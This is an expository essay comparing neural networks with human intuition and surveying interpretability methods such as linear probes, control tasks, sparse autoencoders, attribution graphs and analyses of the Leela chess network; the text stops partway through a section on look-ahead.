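# What neural networks learn to represent, and how far it resembles human intuition

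## Intuition, pattern recognition and the comparison with neural networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Large networks now recognise faces, play board games, translate and hold conversations. They often produce an answer at once, and neither the answer nor the program's code shows why the network gave it. People also make judgements they can't immediately explain. A doctor may feel that a patient is about to get worse before she can point to a symptom, and a reader may sense that a sentence is ungrammatical before finding the error. Many researchers have therefore compared neural networks with human intuition.

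The comparison matters in practice because psychologists have spent decades working out when people's hunches deserve trust, and some of their findings may also apply to machines. Moral philosophers often start from intuitions about what is right, so the comparison also raises the question of whether a program that extracts patterns from millions of human judgements could learn something true about ethics. Both issues depend on what psychologists mean by intuition and on what a network does.

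### Intuition as recognition

An intuition is a judgement that comes quickly, from experience, without awareness of the steps that led to it. The best-known account of how such judgements arise is in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992) by Herbert Simon, who worked on both human problem solving and early artificial intelligence. In his example, a friend asks an expert cook how long a dish should stay in the oven. The cook answers promptly, then adds that she has no systematic rule and goes by experience. Simon thinks her remark already contains the theory. The situation supplies a cue, which gives her access to the answer in memory. Intuition, he writes, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." People recognise a friend in the same way. They know they have recognised her, but they could not list the features they used well enough for a stranger to pick her out.

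This account can apply to machines as well as people. Simon used computers to model recognition with "productions", which are if-then rules such as "if the patient shows these symptoms, retrieve this diagnosis". Anyone can read such a rule and see what triggers it. A neural network has no list of rules to read, so later researchers had to invent ways to examine what happens inside it.

Simon also saw no conflict between intuition and analysis. A chess master who plays many weak opponents at once chooses moves almost entirely by recognition, but plays only a little worse than in a tournament, where players have time to look ahead.

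### Two systems, and the case against them

Psychologists often assign intuition to System 1, their label for thinking that is automatic and almost effortless. System 2 is thinking that is deliberate and takes attention, such as working out 17 × 24. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein distinguish two sources of System 1's intuitive judgements, skill and heuristics. Heuristics are rules of thumb that give the right answer in many cases without following the underlying rule. For example, when told that Julie, a graduating student, read fluently at the age of four, most people immediately imagine university grades about as impressive as her early reading. They have answered an easier question, how impressive she was as a child, and converted the answer into a grade. But early reading predicts university grades only weakly, so a sound guess would be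 much nearer the average.

The two-system picture is far more popular outside the psychology of reasoning than within it. One difficulty is that the properties assigned to each system do not reliably occur together. According to *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, some researchers see only differences of degree, in how automatic a process is or how much working memory it takes, and propose a single process instead of two systems. Wim De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, disputes the assumption that intuition and deliberation each produce their own kind of answer. Experiments give him some support. In one design, participants answer a reasoning problem quickly and then get time to reconsider. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reviews this work and reports that the great majority of people who end with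 the analytical answer had already given it the first time. Time pressure reduces such answers only slightly, so the slow answer may just repeat the fast one.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's *Why do humans reason?* (2011) goes further and treats reasoning as itself a use of intuition. When someone accepts an argument, she must at some point find it evident that the premises support the conclusion. She could ask for a reason to think so, but then she would have to find it evident that this further reason is a good one. According to Philosophy Now's review, *The Enigma of Reason by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber*, the demand for reasons never ends unless some intuition about reasons stands without further support. Mercier and Sperber conclude that one of many intuitive mechanisms specialises in judging whether one thing is a reason for another, and that deliberate reasoning links these judgements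 together.

Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, call dual-process theory "in retreat" within the psychology of reasoning. They are parties to the dispute, however, and many psychologists have revised the theory instead of dropping it. The regress argument does not depend on how the dispute is resolved. If it is right, we learn little about what a process can achieve from calling it "merely intuitive", since a chain of intuitive steps can be an argument. The quality of that argument depends on the steps and on whether anyone checks them.

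### When an intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options, whereas Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement. But they mostly agreed, and they settled on two conditions for skilled intuition. First, the environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, which are things a person can detect that have a stable relationship to what happens next. Second, the person must have had a proper chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

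Nurses in neonatal intensive care can develop reliable intuitions about infection because it produces early signs and they soon learn whether their worry was justified. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers took them through particular cases in detail and identified the cues they were using. Several were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

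Stock picking does not meet the condition of regularity. If public information predicted that a share would rise, traders would already have bought it and raised its price. Stock pickers therefore have no reliable cues to learn, even over decades of practice. Some do well for a while by luck, which feels to them like skill.

Confidence is generally an unreliable guide to whether an intuition is accurate. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he had a powerful sense of knowing how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise evaluating an intuition by looking at the environment and at the person's history of learning it.

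Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. Skill in one task also may not extend to a similar one. For example, an analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

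Kahneman and Klein wrote these conditions for people, but a learning machine can extract something from a domain where human intuition fails, as long as some regularity exists. They cite a review of 136 studies that compared expert judgement with mechanical prediction, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The mechanical method did better in 63, the experts in 8, and in 65 there was no difference. Statistical methods can pick up cues too weak for a person to notice, and they apply them the same way every time.

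### What a neural network is

A network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero. Engineers arrange the units in layers, so that the output of one layer is the input of the next. In the simplest case a layer that receives a list of numbers *x* computes

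*h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*),

where *W* is the table of weights, *b* a list of adjustable constants and *f* the fixed function. The result *h* is the layer's activation: the list of numbers the network computes at that layer for that input. A different photograph gives different activations. The weights stay the same once training is over.

Before training the weights are random and the output is worthless. For each example, a training program compares the network's output with the right one and expresses the error as a single number, the loss *L*. It then works out, for every weight *w*, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

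*w* ← *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *η* sets the size of the step. After very many such steps the network classifies photographs of dogs and cats correctly, including photographs that were not among the examples. Nobody has told it what distinguishes a dog. Whatever regularity it uses lies spread over millions or billions of weights.

A language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Given "The nurse took the baby's", it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the text continues with "temperature" and the network gave that word a probability of 0.2, the loss, which training reduces, is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. A probability of 0.5 would give a loss of about 0.69, so training pushes the probability up. To write text, the system selects a token using the probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the network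 again. After this initial training, developers train the model further on examples of good replies, on people's ratings and on problems whose answers a program can check. Many current models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

By Kahneman and Klein's standard, training on next-token prediction is in one respect ideal, because the network gets more practice than a person could in a lifetime and every prediction is corrected immediately and unambiguously. But the correction concerns only which token came next. Where writers habitually repeat a mistake, predicting the mistake lowers the loss. In later stages of training, the network is rewarded for responses that raters approve of and for right answers to checkable problems. Whether a network has had feedback on its errors therefore depends on the kind of error.

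### The comparison as its proponents make it

In 1986 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that computers could not capture human intuition. *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (Sun, 2024) replies that their argument concerned programs built from explicit symbols and rules, the dominant kind at the time. Large language models (LLMs) work differently, and Sun holds that they correspond well to human intuition, which also rests on similarity, association and statistical regularities that people pick up without noticing. In his view, LLMs lack rigorous logic and dependable manipulation of symbols, which belong to explicit thought.

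Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning (the use of networks with many layers), had made a similar distinction in a 2019 lecture, "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning". He argued that networks performed well at tasks people do quickly and without conscious thought, such as perceiving objects, but that researchers still had to find out how to make them reason step by step in unfamiliar situations.

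AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go allows far too many continuations for a computer to examine them all, so one network proposed promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and a conventional search looked ahead along the proposed lines. In their 2016 paper in *Nature*, the developers pointed out that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its match with the European champion than the chess computer Deep Blue had against Garry Kasparov, and they suggested that this was perhaps closer to the way people play. The networks supplied something like a player's sense of the board, but AlphaGo still relied on search to look ahead. Later chess networks dispense with the search. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, a speculative preprint, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) observe that Simon expected such a search to be guided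 by rules of thumb that a person could state, whereas AlphaGo's search is guided by network weights that nobody can put into words.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a handbook for engineers, instead calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines", because they produce text one token at a time, slowly and at some expense, and can write out their reasoning. Roitman is describing how a model produces a whole answer, whereas the usual comparison concerns the single pass through the network that yields each token. Both descriptions are accurate, but the labels assume that speed, effort and method go together, and even in people they don't always. Mercier and Sperber's account handles the case better, because it allows that a chain of thought could be a series of quick steps that amounts to reasoning if the steps support one another.

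Thomas Trappenberg, in his *Position paper*, accepts that System 1 resembles much of what deep learning can do, but he doubts that the models' written reasoning is more than memorised association. He bases this doubt on how the models are built and offers no experiment. The doubt fits poorly with a counterexample to a well-known mathematical conjecture that, as Chuma and colleagues report, came out of work with an AI model in July 2026. The model could not have memorised a result that nobody had found before, although recombined associations may still have played a large part in finding it.

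### Four claims that often run together

"The network has intuition" can mean any of the following:

1. The network gives the answers people give, including their mistakes.
2. It organises things as people do, so that what people find similar is also close together in its activations.
3. It reaches its answers by a process similar to the one in people.
4. Its answers are correct.

A network can give the same answers as people, group things as people do, use the same process as people, or be correct, and none of these implies another. The same answers can come from different processes, and different procedures can use the same grouping. The same process can give different answers after different experience. Matching people in any of these ways doesn't make a network correct, because people are often wrong.

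Much of the evidence for the comparison supports a weaker claim than its proponents make. Sun cites an experiment in which a language model had to predict what a person with a false belief would do. It was right 74.5% of the time, against 82.7% for human participants. He cites another in which a model, like people, reasoned more accurately when the logically correct conclusion was also believable. Both results are about the answers given, and a model and people with similar success rates could still fail on quite different stories. Sun also cites correlations between a model's judgements of colour similarity and people's, which bear on how the model organises colours. But his thesis is that language models correspond to a kind of process in the human mind, and testing that requires looking at how the models produce their answers. He considers this objection himself, asking whether behaviour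 that exhibits intuition differs from intuition. His evidence also comes from models of 2023 and earlier, before developers routinely trained models to write long chains of thought.

Trappenberg points out that the brain has about as many connections running backward as forward. Standard language models have nothing like this within a single pass. This difference counts against a close match in mechanism, but the two could still be alike in Simon's more abstract terms of cues, memory and retrieval.

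AlphaGo's victories are evidence that its moves were good, whether or not it played like a human. The two conditions of regularity and feedback likewise bear on whether a judgment is likely to be correct, regardless of how closely the method resembles human thinking. A network that learned chess from millions of finished games can deserve trust even if its method is nothing like a grandmaster's, while one that perfectly reproduced a stock picker's hunches would deserve as little trust as the stock picker.

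## How researchers read a network's internal representations

Whether a network organises things as people do, or reaches its answers in a similar way, depends on what happens between the input and the output. Researchers can record every number a network computes, while nobody can record all the activity in a brain. But one layer of a language model may produce 4,096 numbers for each token, and none of them is labelled. Researchers search these numbers for a representation, which is a pattern that carries information about something and that the network can use. Showing that the information is there has proved much easier than showing that the network uses it.

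### Fitting a linear probe

The commonest tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to read one property off a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model registers that a sentence is in the past tense. She runs a few thousand sentences through the model, half of them in the past tense, and saves the activation *h* at one layer for each. The model's own weights stay fixed. She then fits

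*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*),

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, *w*·*h* is the sum of the products and *b* is a constant. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so *p* can serve as an estimated probability that the sentence is in the past tense. Fitting means adjusting *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for past-tense sentences and close to 0 for the others. Finally she tests the probe on sentences she kept out of the fitting. If it succeeds, *w* marks a direction: a line in the space of activations along which some property increases or decreases.

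A probe must be tested on new sentences because it can classify its training examples perfectly even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose 2,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each are labelled by coin flips. The probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers and only 2,000 conditions to meet, for instance that *w*·*h* + *b* should equal 1 for every "heads" and −1 for every "tails". If the activations are in general position (none is an exact weighted combination of the others), the probe can meet all these conditions however the coins land. It then classifies all 2,000 examples correctly but is right only about half the time on new ones. Even with about 8,200 examples, there is an even chance that a probe can separate randomly assigned labels perfectly.

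### Control tasks

Testing a probe on held-out examples reveals whether it has memorised individual examples, but a probe can also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Suppose it has to label each word in a sentence by part of speech. "Dog" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that detects which word it has been given can memorise the usual label. It will then succeed on new sentences containing the same words, even if the network encodes nothing about grammar.

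Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on activations from ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes had nearly the same held-out accuracy on the real labels, but the more powerful one could have got most of its score by memorising words.

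A control task depends on each word keeping the same random label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, omits this detail and describes a control task as random labels for inputs. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), researchers shuffled the labels across examples, and accuracy on a three-way task fell from between 0.69 and 0.91 to about 0.33, which is chance. But almost any probe, however powerful, would fall to chance on this test, because labels shuffled this way follow no rule that carries over to new examples.

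Researchers now design controls to rule out particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation copied from a chain of thought will help a model solve a task. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

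Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on random word labels, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. The activations contain the word's identity, so a sufficiently powerful probe should be able to learn the random labels from them. A failed probe is also weak evidence, because it shows only that a linear probe cannot read the property at that place in the network (*Excess Separability*, 2026).

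### The linear representation hypothesis

Probes are usually linear because many researchers expect networks to represent properties as directions, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. It gained support from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models assign to words. Subtracting the list for "queen" from the list for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting the list for "woman" from the list for "man". But how well such analogies work depends heavily on the test. For one set of embeddings, accuracy was 75% on an early test and under 30% on a larger one.

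Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that they didn't all mean the same thing by it. In the strong version, every feature a network uses is a direction. This is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which keeps Sunday next to Monday as a straight line would not. In the weak version, some features are directions. This is true but almost impossible to refute, since any counterexample can count as one of the other features.

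Lee and colleagues propose that a claim about linear representation should specify the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data, and whether the claim is that the representation forms or that the model uses it. A feature is linearly represented if some linear readout predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. The model uses that representation if a specified change to it produces the corresponding change in the output. The drawback is that a result for one model, place, feature or dataset can no longer be assumed to hold for another. For instance, some models represent the relation between a country and its capital linearly but not the relation between a company and its chief executive, apparently because countries and their capitals occur together more often in the training data. The mathematical arguments for linearity also cover only the last layer, whereas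 experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

Even the word "direction" is ambiguous, which is one reason why Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, speak of a family of claims. A direction can be a displacement, which is the change in the activation when a property is present, or it can be the weights a probe uses to read the property. Suppose an activation has two numbers and both the displacement and the probe weights are (1, 1). An engineer can often double the first number and halve the weight that the next layer gives it without changing the network's behaviour. The displacement is now (2, 1), but the probe needs weights of (½, 1) to give the same reading. The displacement and the probe weights no longer point the same way, so a probe's weights alone cannot show which change to an activation would add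 the property.

Adding up directions also loses the order of the items. If an activation is just the sum of its items' vectors, the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same activation. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that networks instead bind each item to its position and add up the pairs: *h* ≈ Σ *fᵢ* ⊗ *rᵢ*, where *fᵢ* is the vector for the item, *rᵢ* is the vector for its position, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. They trained small networks to copy or reverse sequences, then replaced the activations with ones built from such a formula. The networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. In large language models the formula captured over 60% of the variation, though only for short sentences with one fixed structure.

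### When a probe works on an untrained network

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, raise the problem that a linear probe could succeed because a layer is wide, even if the network has learned nothing. Better controls on the probe do not solve this problem. A network with random weights computes many arbitrary nonlinear functions of its input. With enough of these functions, some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth property of the input, and a linear probe is a weighted sum.

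A world model usually means an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of the process that produced the data. Kutluozen and colleagues define a stricter "linear world model", in which the activations are a linear function of the chosen factors plus a small remainder, so the factors account for most of the variation. They contrast this with the opposite extreme, where a linear probe can still read the factors well but the factors account for little of the variation.

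They propose three tests to tell these cases apart. The first is to reverse the probe and predict the activations from the factors. The second is to check whether the factors account for the directions in which the activations vary most. The third is to train a probe on one visual style and try it on another. Low scores rule out a linear world model of those factors, but the tests cannot prove that the network has one, even when scores are high.

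In a simulation, the input depended on two hidden numbers. A linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. It scored 1.000 on two networks trained to report the numbers, so it could not distinguish between those two either. The reverse test measured how much of the variation in each network's activations the two numbers explained. They explained only about 20% in the untrained network, compared with 78% or 99% in the trained networks, depending on whether training penalised large weights.

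The main experiment used DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. The researchers drew scenes of four people and two animals in two styles, then used a probe to predict the figures' positions from the model's activations. The probe explained 88% of the variation in position for the trained model. For an untrained copy it explained 33%, which rose to 66% when the researchers tuned the probe better, so the model needed no training for much of the probe's apparent success. Positions explained 18% of the variation in the trained model's activations and 2% in the untrained copy's. When the researchers applied the probe to the other drawing style, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one.

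DINOv3 had evidently learned something about position, but position did not dominate its representations. In larger versions of the model, positions were easier to read but accounted for a smaller share of the variation in the representations. On two standard benchmarks, the probe read positions better from the trained model than from its untrained copy, yet the trained model scored lower on the reverse test.

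Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a linear representation. They are right about what a probe can establish, but most models would fail their strict standard for reasons that don't count against the models. A general-purpose vision model has to represent far more than the positions of six figures, and a property that accounts for 2% of the variation could still determine the output. Testing whether it does requires experiments that change the activations.

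### Interventions

An activation can contain information that no later layer uses. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) studied when information is merely available and when it seems ready for use. Their model worked through nested true-or-false expressions one step at a time. For each intermediate result, they measured how cleanly the activations for "true" separated from those for "false". Separation peaked just before the model wrote the result, dropped, and then rose to a lower peak when the next step needed that result. A trained probe could still read the result accurately long after the first peak. The timing suggests that the model uses the result at the peaks, but this evidence is only observational.

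To test whether a network uses the information it represents, researchers change its activations and see whether the output changes as predicted. There are three common ways to do this.

- **Swapping.** The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other and sees whether the answer follows it. Copying a whole activation transfers everything it carries. To test one property, she can swap only the part that lies along chosen directions: *h*′ = *h* − *Ph* + *Ph*ₛ, where *h*ₛ comes from the other input and *P* picks out that part.
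- **Adding a direction.** She averages the activations of examples with the property, subtracts the average for examples without it, and adds some multiple of the difference *v* to a new activation: *h*′ = *h* + *αv*. If *v* stands for French, the model might start to write in French.
- **Removing a direction.** With *v* scaled to length 1, she computes *h*′ = *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*, which deletes whatever the activation had along that line. If the network needs the information there, its performance should drop. It may not drop if the network holds a second copy elsewhere.

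Pushing an activation far enough in almost any direction will disturb a network, so a change in the output doesn't prove that the network uses the property in question. Researchers therefore compare the effect with that of other edits of the same size. In the experiments reported in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a cue in the prompt changed the models' decisions, and the researchers could read the cue accurately from the activations. Some edits also changed the models' explanations. But in the main analysis of three models, none of the evidence that the explanations depended on the cue held up against its control. The paper recommends comparing an edit with one along a direction computed from scrambled labels, since a random direction of the same length can be too weak a control.

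### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Probes and interventions both require the researcher to name a property in advance. Listing whatever a network represents would be better, but researchers can't do this reliably by examining single units, because many units respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap.

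Suppose a layer holds a single number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, where *f*₁ is positive if a text is in French and zero otherwise, and *f*₂ is positive if the text mentions a dog and zero otherwise. For a French text that doesn't mention a dog, *h* is positive, and for an English text that does, *h* is negative, so a rule that turns negative numbers into zero can recover *f*₁ from *h* and *f*₂ from −*h*. Both readings are wrong for a French text that mentions a dog, but this seldom happens if both features are rare. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that as two features stored this way become rarer, such a nonlinear readout recovers almost all the variation in them, whereas the best linear readout recovers only half. A linear probe can therefore miss a feature that the network stores as a direction.

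A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these overlapping features without labels. It computes

*z* = *f*(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ) and *ĥ* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d,

and training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁.

The list *z* is much longer than *h*, often 32 times as long. The first term of the objective rewards an accurate reconstruction of *h*. The second penalises the total size of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. Each entry of *z* is a candidate feature, and the matching column of *W*_d is its direction. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. In 2024 a team at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they increased its activation, the model's replies mentioned the bridge more often.

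A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activations well without finding the features the network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all common ones.

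Korznikov and colleagues used real language models, whose true features are unknown, to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had largely fixed at random. The random versions did nearly as well, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions of the features held up, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. This is somewhat less damaging than it sounds, because one of the successful baselines let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. Within that limit, a direction that starts with zero similarity to a real feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 to it. Even so, good results on the standard scores are clearly not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found what the network represents.

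*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two earlier results that support the same conclusion. One team found that two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starts shared only about 30% of their features. Another found that ordinary linear probes did better than probes built on autoencoder features, even when data was scarce or noisy.

The failure is not universal. The fourth autoencoder in Korznikov's artificial test, which allows only a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43% of the true features, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. *Tree SAE* (2026) lists practical uses, including steering models, comparing one model with another and tracing computations. Shi and colleagues also think the features are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings. These are good reasons to keep using autoencoders,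 but a feature can be useful for steering without being one of the units the network itself uses. An autoencoder feature can therefore suggest what a network represents, but further tests are needed to establish it.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers build attribution graphs to show how features combine to produce an answer. They first train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict the output of part of the network from its input. They then replace those parts with the transcoders to get a replacement model made of features they can inspect. Each graph covers one prompt and shows which features were active and how much each contributed to later features and to the answer. The graph also includes error terms for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.

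Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the model first worked out the state, without writing it down, and then used it to find the capital.

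*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such a graph primarily explains the replacement model, and that matching outputs cannot show that the original works the same way inside. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports that transcoders for two small language models explain only about 70 to 80% of the variation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that a transcoder can imitate the separate parts of a model fairly well and still change the whole model's predictions. Simplified versions of the network's own units preserved those predictions much better.

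The objection only partly applies to the Texas experiment, because the researchers made the swap in the original model and observed its answer. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce an answer as precise as "Sacramento". Without the swap, the graph would have been only a hypothesis about the original model.

### Ranking the evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence about networks into three levels from the theory of causation. Association shows that an activation and a property occur together. Intervention shows that changing the activation changes the output on average over the prompts tested. A counterfactual claim is about whether the output for one particular input would have been different if the activation had been different. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next.

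Verbal descriptions of autoencoder features are weaker evidence than they look. A good description predicts when a feature becomes active, but this shows only association, even if the description reads like an account of what the network is thinking. Researchers can test a counterfactual claim about a single input by rerunning the network with one activation changed, so Joshi and colleagues seem too pessimistic about such cases when they consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable without additional controlled data. It is harder to know that the edit changed only the intended concept, such as "Texas".

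From weakest to strongest, the evidence runs roughly as follows:

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe fits its training examples | Nothing, if each activation has more numbers than there are examples |
| A probe succeeds on new examples | Information about the property is available at that layer |
| It also clearly beats a control task and an untrained copy of the network | Training made the information easier to read |
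| Editing the activation changes the output more than control edits do | The network uses something that the edit changed |
| The edit produces the specific output predicted, including on new kinds of input | The network uses that property in the way proposed |

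## Chess networks that choose a move without search

Psychologists studied expert intuition in chess long before computers played the game well. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and strong player, asked grandmasters and good club players to think aloud while they chose a move. The grandmasters chose better moves, but they did not look much further ahead or compare many more possibilities. Good moves occurred to them early. They could also reconstruct almost all of a position from memory after looking at it for a few seconds, which the weaker players could not.

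In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the memory test and added boards with randomly placed pieces. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, a master correctly placed about 16 of some 25 pieces and a beginner about four. The master did no better than the beginner on the random boards, so his advantage did not come from a better general memory. Chase and Simon concluded that masters have learned tens of thousands of familiar groups of pieces, and that recognising a group can bring a suitable move to mind. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, chess is well suited to learning such patterns, because its rules never change and every game ends in a clear result.

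### How search trains the network

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source program based on the same design, so researchers can download and examine its network. The network's two main outputs are the policy, which is a probability for every legal move, and the value, which is an estimate of how the game will end.

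During a game, a search program uses both outputs. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Leela's search starts from the current position again and again, and each time it follows the move with the highest

*Q* + *cP* √*T* / (1 + *N*).

Here *Q* is the average value of the positions examined after that move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. *P* is the policy's probability for the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *T* is the total number of tries for all moves. The second term, weighted by *c*, favours moves with a high policy probability and few tries. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes the result in the averages of the moves that led there.

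Suppose there are two legal moves. The policy gives a probability of 0.85 to a retreat that is always worth −0.2, and 0.15 to a sacrifice that is always worth 0.9. Let *c* be 2 and let an untried move start with a provisional value of −0.2. The search tries the retreat five times. By then the retreat scores 0.43 and the sacrifice 0.47, so the sixth try goes to the sacrifice. Because the sacrifice has a high value, it also gets most of the later tries, and after 100 tries it has had 86 and the retreat 14.

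Training moves the policy towards these shares. In the example, the loss is −0.14 ln *P*(retreat) − 0.86 ln *P*(sacrifice). It starts at 1.65 and reaches its minimum of 0.40 when the policy gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.86. Over many games, the policy learns to suggest immediately the moves that first took a search to find, such as the sacrifice when a similar position comes up. The value output learns from the final results of the games.

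Leela's policy network plays well even without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess when the network moves after a single pass through its 15 layers. Sandmann and colleagues measured 2,099 to 2,306, depending on the time limit, but their version played only against other programs, so the two results are hard to compare.

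### Human concepts in the activations

In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained linear probes on AlphaZero's activations to look for concepts that people use, such as king safety and threats. They found many of these concepts, although AlphaZero had never trained on a human game. Some human chess concepts are evidently useful enough that a program learns them in the course of learning to win.

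The match seems to weaken deeper in a network. Lomasov and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes recognised human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a strong chess network, but with only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. Accuracy also fell by 10 to 20% on positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces before the game. They took this drop as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. If it does, it resembles people, since Chase and Simon's master also lost his advantage when the arrangement of the pieces was unfamiliar. The decline in deeper layers is ambiguous too, because the linear probes may have missed concepts that were still there, and the last layers have to produce a move rather than describe the position.

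Sandmann and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to follow the choice of a move through the network's layers, numbered 0 to 14. They removed the contributions of all layers after a given point and fed the activations to the part of the network that computes the policy, which showed the move the network would play if it stopped there. In a tournament between these truncated versions, playing strength rose from 351 rating points at the input to 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10 and 2,268 for the whole network.

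In one puzzle, the winning move is a knight sacrifice that leads to mate. The readings ranked queen moves of all kinds highest at the input and captures highest in the early layers. The knight sacrifice ranked first after layer 6, but a queen check that loses the queen ranked first after layers 9 and 10, and a rook move after layer 12. The sacrifice rose to 87.5% only after that. A chess player would recognise each stage as a rule of thumb, such as capturing whatever is available or giving check.

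### Looking ahead within a single pass

Human experts also calculate, working through moves and replies before they choose. Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela's policy network does something similar internally. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook move, and its choice of the knight move should depend on that information.

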